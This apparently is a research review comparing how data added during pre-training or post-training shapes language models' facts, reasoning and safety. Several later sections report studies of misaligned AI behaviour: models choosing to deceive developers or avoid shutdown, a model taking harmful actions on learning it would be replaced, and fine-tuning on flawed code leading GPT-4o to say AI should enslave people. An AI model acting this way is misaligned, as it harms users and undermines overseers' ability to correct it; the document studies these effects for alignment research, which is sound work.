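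Preference training might not need such a list, since labellers judge the model's own answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-c$. A model that would be right with probability $p$ should answer only if

$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points and declining to answer scores 0, a model should always guess when $c$ is 0. It should answer only when it is more than 50% sure if $c$ is 1, and more than 75% sure if $c$ is 3. Preference labels will therefore discourage a model from making up answers only if labellers notice wrong answers and penalise them heavily.

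InstructGPT invented content about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where labellers could check the answer against the prompt. But a labeller would have to look up an unfamiliar date of birth, and one who didn't might prefer a precise wrong date to an admission of ignorance. Neither Gekhman's nor Kaplan's group trained on preferences, so their results don't show whether preference labels would work better than SFT for teaching new facts.

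### Facts a model has memorised but can't use

Even after fine-tuning, a model can also fail to answer questions about a fact that was in its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* by inventing 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They pre-trained small networks from random weights on biographies of these people alone. They then fine-tuned the networks on six questions about each of 50,000 people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other 50,000.

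When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the network memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because these always came straight after the name. Much of the remaining accuracy could have come from guessing New York as the place of work. Networks more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, failed as well. Fine-tuning with adapters also failed, which makes it unlikely that the network had stored the answers in a usable form and then lost them during fine-tuning.

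Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the cause by training simple classifiers to read the facts from the network's internal state partway through a biography. The classifiers could barely identify the employer until just before the text named it. The network had apparently learned to associate the company with the person's birth date and university together, but not with the person's name. A question supplies only the name, so it doesn't trigger that association.

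Varied text fixed the problem, as the table shows.

| Biographies in pre-training | Correct answers about the other people (%) |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed order | 9.7 |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41 |
| One wording, five sentence orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, shuffled sentences | 96.6 |
| One per person, with questions about half the people mixed in | 86.6 |

Changing the order of the facts helped more than changing their wording. When the facts could appear in any order, the name was the only reliable clue to each one, and the classifiers could identify all six as soon as the name appeared.

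In the last row, the questions were part of pre-training instead of coming afterwards. The network first learned facts about the people in the questions, then connected those facts to the same people's biographies, and finally applied that connection to people who appeared only in biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying for a test from past exam papers. The questions helped the network store the facts properly when they were included in pre-training, although they had failed to draw out the facts when used afterwards.

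These networks were trained only on biographies, so the failure may be less severe in models trained on the web. *How do language models learn facts?*, a 2025 study that reuses the design, cites earlier evidence that small models trained on such biographies store and use facts much as large language models do. But Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varied biographies of some people can improve accuracy for people who have only one. When they added five varied biographies for each of 100,000 "celebrities", accuracy for people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the fine-tuning questions concerned only the celebrities. Adding other kinds of general text didn't help. A model trained on many varied biographies may therefore store a rare one well, but it may not do the same for a type of document that was rare in its training data.

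### Rewriting a small library

Someone who has only one copy of each document can create the missing variety. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) did this in *Synthetic continued pretraining* with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. They tested Llama 3 8B on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about these texts, without showing it the texts. The base model got 39.5% right.

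Continuing pre-training on the original texts made the score slightly worse. Paraphrasing them repeatedly helped, but the gains had slowed by 38 million tokens of paraphrases. The researchers' method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in a document and then write about how pairs and triples of them are related. It produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for each token of the source. Training on these twice raised the score to 56.2%. According to *Continually self-improving AI*, this took about 41 hours on eight GPUs, with some general text mixed in to limit forgetting.

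GPT-4 itself scored 51.3% without the texts, so the smaller model wasn't only copying what GPT-4 already knew about them. Rewriting adds no new facts, but it can state connections that the source leaves implicit. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, a model may learn both links and still miss the one between A and C. EntiGraph can write that link out. In a simplified model of the process, Yang and colleagues find that the share of links the model knows after $t$ rewritten passages is about

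$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\Big(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big)$$

where $p$ is the share of links the source states directly and $C$ is the further share that one can deduce from it. A fraction $\mu(k)$ of those deducible links each has a chance $a_k$ of turning up in any one passage. Links that turn up easily are learned early, so progress slows, and it stops once the deducible links run out. The formula fits the measured scores well. Over much of the range, each doubling of the synthetic text added about the same number of points.

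Rewriting documents takes far more computation than direct fine-tuning, but it lets a model answer questions nobody anticipated, and it needs no more human writing than the original documents. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model each new fact with a single question and answer, repeated over several passes, while EntiGraph used almost 100,000 tokens per test question. But Kaplan and colleagues tested new facts with the questions the model had trained on, whereas Yang and colleagues tested EntiGraph with questions the model had never seen. Direct fine-tuning needs little computation when someone knows in advance which questions people will ask.

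The usual alternative is retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Llama scored 60.4% with retrieval alone, higher than with EntiGraph training alone, and 62.6% with both. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, later beat retrieval by training the newer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on machine-written documents and machine-written questions and answers, both based on the same texts. With either kind alone, scores levelled off below those for retrieval. With an equal mixture, they kept improving up to 700 million tokens, reaching 67.0%, compared with about 65% for retrieval. Writing each document around a particular question raised the score to about 68%. The full method beat retrieval in five of the six combinations of two models and three document collections.

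When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the training data, questions and answers taught more per token than documents did, but only if each answer included a short explanation. Answers without explanations led to poor accuracy, so fine-tuning sets that pair each question with just a name or date, like those in most of the experiments on unknown facts, may teach facts poorly.

Larger models need less rewriting. Han and colleagues estimate that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model would match retrieval after training on 102 times as many tokens as the source contains, while a 1.7-billion-parameter one would need 813 times as many. Both figures are extrapolations, since the runs in that comparison stopped at about 50 times the source's length. Even for the larger model, a hundredfold expansion is a large requirement, given that it was already trained on trillions of tokens.

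### What a few thousand examples can supply

LIMA needed only 30 dialogues to become much better at conversation because a habit of responding applies to every later exchange, whereas a date of birth helps with one question. Han and colleagues found that the same data could teach both general habits and specific facts. Mixing in questions about unrelated medical records made training on stories more efficient, evidently because the questions taught the model how to recall what it had read. Questions about the stories themselves worked better still, since they also supplied facts from the stories.

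A few thousand examples can thus teach a model a way of recalling facts, and can also teach it a few thousand separate facts, at some risk to similar ones. Post-training may also help a model use new facts, as Raghavendra and colleagues found with information from after the pre-training cutoff. A company could use a few thousand examples to teach a model 3,000 product codes, but the same number of questions about its engineering manuals would cover only a small part of what they contain and how the parts relate. For the manuals, the company would need retrieval or rewritten text hundreds of times as long as the originals.

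## Putting the same data into pre-training or after it

A developer who trains a model from the start can add new data during pre-training or after it, while a company working with a finished model can add its manuals only afterward. Experiments on this choice come close to comparing $S(n + x, z)$ with $S(n, z + x)$, where the same extra data $x$ goes into either pre-training or post-training. Few of them match the amounts exactly, so it matters how much data each stage received.

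### Scoring text throughout pre-training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, made an early attempt with networks of 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of text. Software scored every sentence or line of the training data. A classifier trained on ratings of online comments scored offensive language. Other tools counted personal details, such as names and email addresses, and violations of a Python style guide.

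The method that worked best overall, conditional training, puts a marker before each segment of text. The marker means "good" if the segment's score passes a threshold and "bad" if it doesn't. The network then learns to predict the marked text in the usual way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta\big(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots\big)$$

Here $x^i$ is the $i$-th segment and $c^i$ is its marker. When someone uses the model, software supplies the "good" marker first. The model can therefore learn grammar and facts from an offensive page without imitating it by default.

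Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The model did slightly better than an ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, but its text was less varied and it did worse on programming problems. Discarding low-scoring documents also reduced unwanted text, but it harmed general ability more than conditional training did on two of the three tasks.

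Korbak and colleagues then took networks partway through ordinary pre-training and used the scores only for the rest of the run. The model produced 1.3 personal details per 1,000 characters when trained with scores throughout, 1.8 with scores in the second half only, and 2.3 with scores in the last tenth only.

The first model learned from ten times as many scored tokens as the third, so these figures don't show that a scored token helps more early than late. The case for starting early is stronger when data is counted in human judgements. Once people have rated enough comments to train a classifier, it can score any amount of text, and the same ratings reduced offensive language more when the classifier scored the text for the whole run. However, the comparison leaves out standard RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning as the late method but couldn't get competitive results.

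*Introspective X Training* (2026) later used a similar method to improve the abilities of much larger models. A reward model writes a short critique of each piece of training data, and the critique goes before the text. This made training up to 2.8 times as compute-efficient in models with 7.5 to 12 billion parameters and up to 18 trillion training tokens.

### Safety data before and after ordinary post-training

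Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrote harmful text as well as tagging it. They sorted 600 billion tokens by harmfulness, partly with a classifier trained on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. A language model rewrote harmful passages as explanations of the danger, producing about 100 billion tokens. The researchers turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and into lessons about why the request is wrong. They also inserted a warning tag at scattered points in harmful text.

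They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on this data and measured how often it went along with harmful requests. Before any post-training, it did so 11% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on ordinary web text. Safety fine-tuning then brought both close to zero, so a test at that point would have suggested that the early data had achieved nothing. The difference reappeared after more fine-tuning on an unrelated, harmless task:

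| Pre-training data | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8 |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6 |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0 |
| The same, with warning tags | about 8 |

Removing harmful text made the model less safe, perhaps because the model never learned to recognise such text. Software can also use the tags to steer the model away from harmful text during generation, which may explain part of the last step.

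When the researchers used the tags only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. This comparison comes closest to changing only the training stage, but tagging throughout pre-training covers far more text than tagging a small fine-tuning set. The table has the same problem because the safer models received up to 100 billion tokens of extra safety material. The experiment shows that a large amount of early data has a lasting effect beyond that of ordinary safety training, but not what the same amount would have done later.

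*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the same delayed effect with data unrelated to safety. Billion-parameter models that had seen some of the post-training data during pre-training did about as well after post-training as models that hadn't, but often did much better after another round of fine-tuning.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that introducing safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pre-training produced the safest base models under ordinary sampling. Starting at the beginning worked best only when software used the warning tags to steer the output.

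### Stories about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models learn how an AI behaves from what they read about AI. They pre-trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and added 5.5 billion tokens of machine-written articles, stories and textbook chapters. In one version of these documents, the AIs resisted temptations such as deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown, while in another they gave in.

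Each test question put the model in such a situation and offered two actions. Without the added documents, the base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The stories of good behaviour lowered this to 9%, while filtering out most discussion of AI lowered it only to 31%. Stories of bad behaviour raised it to 51%. The documents covered the same situations as these questions, but the stories of good behaviour also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on questions from a textbook that the researchers had kept out of the documents.

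All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 4 billion tokens of SFT and 270,000 preference pairs. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on good stories did so 9% of the time. This doesn't compare the two stages fairly, because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned users asking for dangerous or offensive things, not AIs pursuing their own ends. Tice and colleagues didn't test the same material at both stages by turning the stories into demonstrations for SFT.

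The researchers did vary when they added the documents. One model was trained on 500 million tokens of them in a short run at the end of base training, mixed with an equal amount of earlier data. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on 11 times as many document tokens throughout. Per token, the late documents were much more effective. Adding the documents lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, though the researchers lacked the budget for repeat runs to see how much of this was chance.

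The effect was much weaker in a larger reasoning model. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI added 340 million tokens of the same documents to the training of a model the size of o4-mini, before reasoning-focused SFT and reinforcement learning. The model still answered Tice's questions somewhat better after good stories than after bad ones. But in more realistic conversations, it did about equally well after either kind, and generally at least as well as without any stories. In tests of agents, neither kind made a clear difference. The documents may mostly have made the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent in the model, however the stories ended. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the stories, so the experiment doesn't show how the two would combine.

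### Explaining a rule and demonstrating it

Training on documents first can also change how a model generalizes from later demonstrations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on identical statements of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One model had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second expressed more pro-American opinions.

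They then trained Qwen models on 41 million tokens of documents about a set of principles before fine-tuning them on ordinary conversations. In the test, each model managed a company's email and discovered that it was about to be replaced. Without this training, Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions in 68% of cases. With both documents and demonstrations, it did so in 5%, and neither worked nearly as well alone.

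With the documents, the model reached a similar result using about a fortieth as many demonstrations. If the saving held for the largest set, of 80,000 demonstrations, the documents would replace 78,000 of them. The documents total 41 million tokens, so they would save data overall, measured in tokens, only if the demonstrations averaged more than about 525 tokens each. For a second model, Qwen3-32B, the advantage disappeared with enough demonstrations that included written reasoning, though both methods' results were by then so close to zero that the test could hardly distinguish them.

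A few contrary demonstrations can undo this preparation. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens about a charter for sharing work fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and picking the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

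Replacing 164 of those assignments with ones that favoured the lowest price reduced this to 13%. The paper gives two figures for the total length of these examples, 45,000 and 80,000 tokens. On either figure, the documents were at least 2,000 times as long. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

The imbalance makes more sense given that the other 8,028 assignments contained no information about which motive to follow, so the 164 were the only relevant demonstrations. The 164 also had the same form as the test, while most of the documents described the charter in prose.

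The documents did help with rules that no demonstration covered. When Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, documents about all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Most of these results come from one run per condition in a simple invented setting.

### Whether SFT can catch up on reasoning

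The largest comparison for ability is NVIDIA's *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025). The researchers pre-trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One model saw only general text, mathematics and code. For the others, a fifth of the tokens came from questions with worked answers. These were drawn from a large, varied collection of 336 billion tokens, a small set of 1.2 million carefully reasoned examples, or both. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the small set.

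| Reasoning data in pre-training | Average before SFT | Average after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with twice the SFT data | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The two averages cover different tests, and the ones used after SFT are harder, so the drop across each row doesn't mean the models got worse. The gap between the first and last models was similar after reinforcement learning, when they averaged 37.9 and 56.7. On AIME 2024, they scored 12.3% and 45.2%.

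Akter and colleagues conclude that SFT can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pre-training. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because they only doubled the usual SFT data for the model that lacked reasoning data in pre-training. They didn't train it afterwards on the roughly 200 billion tokens of reasoning data that the comparison models received in pre-training.

The third row comes closer to using the same data at both stages. That model was trained on the small set many times in pre-training and again in SFT. It finished 3.3 points above the model that had only the doubled SFT. Most of the larger advantage in the last two rows therefore came from reasoning data that the first model was never trained on.

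The best data also differed between stages. The large collection was more useful in pre-training, but models that had seen reasoning data averaged only 31.5 after SFT on it, compared with 45.0 after SFT on the small set. For a model pre-trained on the large collection, doubling the amount of that data in SFT lowered the mathematics average from 28.4 to 23.5. A dataset's value per token can therefore depend heavily on the stage in which it is used, so a single figure for it is misleading.

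### The same 300 million tokens at both stages

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) compared using specialised data only after pre-training with using the same data both during and after it. They work at or with DatologyAI, which prepares training data and so has an interest in the answer. They took three specialised collections of about 300 million tokens each and pre-trained billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. They pre-trained some models only on general web text and others on a mixture in which a specialised collection was repeated to make up 0.1% to 5% of the tokens. They then trained every model on the specialised collection alone until its predictions on held-out text stopped improving.

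| Collection | Reduction in final loss | Fewer pre-training tokens for the same loss | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

The reductions in loss are small, but loss falls so slowly late in pre-training that matching them with general text alone would take a lot more of it. A model trained on 114 billion tokens with music in the mixture did as well as one trained on 200 billion without it. The gain was smallest for chemistry, which the researchers think is closest to ordinary web text.

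They attribute the advantage to less overfitting. When music made up 5% of the pre-training data, the model saw the music collection 33 times during pre-training, yet it still overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model seeing the music for the first time. The general text around each passage seems to stop the network from memorising it. Models that had seen the music early also forgot less general knowledge, because they had less left to learn in fine-tuning. Mixing general text into fine-tuning helped too, but it didn't replace early exposure. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) likewise found an extra benefit from early exposure in two of three subjects.

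With smaller collections, the result reversed. When the researchers cut the music to 3 or 30 million tokens, mixing it in from the start became less helpful as pre-training got longer, and sometimes did harm. The number of passes over a collection $D$ is

$$E = \frac{T\,\delta}{|D|}$$

where $T$ is the length of pre-training and $\delta$ the collection's share of it. Even at a share of 0.1%, 200 billion tokens include 67 passes over 3 million. For 30 million tokens, adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens of pre-training worked better than adding it from the start. For 3 million, the model overfitted even then.

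Most of the small datasets in earlier sections fall below this range. A model would see LIMA's 750,000 tokens 267 times if they made up 0.1% of its pre-training data. The experiment measured how well models predict specialised text, not how well they follow instructions, but it gives little reason to spread a LIMA-sized dataset over a whole pre-training run.

### Broad effects from narrow fine-tuning

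A small dataset used after pre-training can still change a model's behavior far outside the dataset's subject. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selection of open-ended questions unrelated to code, some saying that AI should enslave people. The original model almost never gave misaligned answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data said they needed the flawed code for a class on security, so the flaws alone didn't cause it.

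The data contained no views about humanity, so the model must have generalised from something the examples implied about whoever was answering. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to kinds of character. Training on bad answers in many subjects strengthened these directions, and one "toxic persona" direction influenced the misalignment especially strongly.

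Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of persona features in four open-weight models. Adjusting a single feature could make an aligned model misbehave or bring a misaligned one close to normal. They searched a million web documents for text that matched the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a question before narrow fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

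On this account, pre-training teaches the model many characters, and fine-tuning only has to select one. Selecting a character that the model would otherwise adopt one time in a thousand takes about 10 bits of information, no matter how many opinions the character has.

Broad effects can also be useful. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and saw improvements on dozens of tests, including some on subjects the training didn't cover. But broad effects make the gain per example hard to define, because a test of secure coding would have missed most of what Betley's 6,000 examples changed.

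### Drift back towards pre-training

Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that changes from small datasets are fragile because of their size. They treat training as compression and define a model's compression rate on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ as

$$\gamma_\theta^{\mathcal{D}} = \frac{H(\mathcal{D})}{H_\theta(\mathcal{D})}$$

where $H(\mathcal{D})$ is the entropy of the data, the fewest bits that could describe it, and $H_\theta(\mathcal{D})$ is the number of bits the model needs. In their theory, when further training disturbs the model, the compression rate on each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pre-training set is a thousand times larger than the alignment set, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about a thousand times faster. They call this tendency to spring back elasticity.

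For example, if a model predicted each of GPT-3's 300 billion pre-training tokens worse by a thousandth of a bit, its total loss would rise by 300 million bits. All of InstructGPT's demonstrations contained only about 1.7 million bits. A model trained to keep the total loss small would therefore lose accuracy on the demonstrations first.

Ji and colleagues found experimentally that a model reached a lower loss when trained back towards its earlier behaviour than when trained forward. According to the summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models trained on more alignment data behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when later training pushed in the opposite direction. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pre-training.

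The argument explains why alignment might fade, but it assumes the model compresses both datasets at once. Pre-training data usually isn't used in later training, and the most recent data has an advantage that token counts don't capture. The theory also relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation, and they didn't test it over a complete course of training.

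The voyage experiment is hard to explain by size alone. The model's preference for low prices may have come from pre-training, in which case losing the charter would be a return to that earlier preference. But 164 examples favouring the charter also weakened the opposite preference, cutting profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46% in a model trained on documents about maximising profit. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that small amounts of harmless data can likewise reverse emergent misalignment. That could be a return to the model's usual character or another case of recent data outweighing earlier data.

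### The cost of redoing each stage

Early data is hard to change, even where it works better. Each of Tice's runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a type of NVIDIA processor. At the same speed per token, the run that added stories at the end would take about 36 hours, and the 4 billion tokens of SFT about 145. After rewriting the stories, a developer could repeat both late stages in around 1% of the computing time needed to start again, and would lose only 2 percentage points on the test of misaligned choices. OpenAI says it adds its documents late for a similar reason, because developers can try out a change at that stage with less risk.

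Including specialised data in pre-training can still be cheaper overall if the data is stable and people use the model heavily. Baek and colleagues compared a billion-parameter model pre-trained with specialised data with a 3-billion-parameter model that only needed fine-tuning. The smaller model cost more to train but less to run, and its total cost became lower after about a trillion tokens of use. Many companies don't have this choice because they start from a model someone else pre-trained.

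Preferences change more than facts about music or chemistry. OpenAI told labellers to reward humility, which may have taught InstructGPT to hedge on simple questions. To correct that, the company could give labellers new instructions and repeat post-training, which took less than 2% as much compute as pre-training. If it had instead scored all 300 billion tokens of GPT-3's training text by the same standard, it would have had to rescore them and retrain the model, or try to correct the hedging in post-training.
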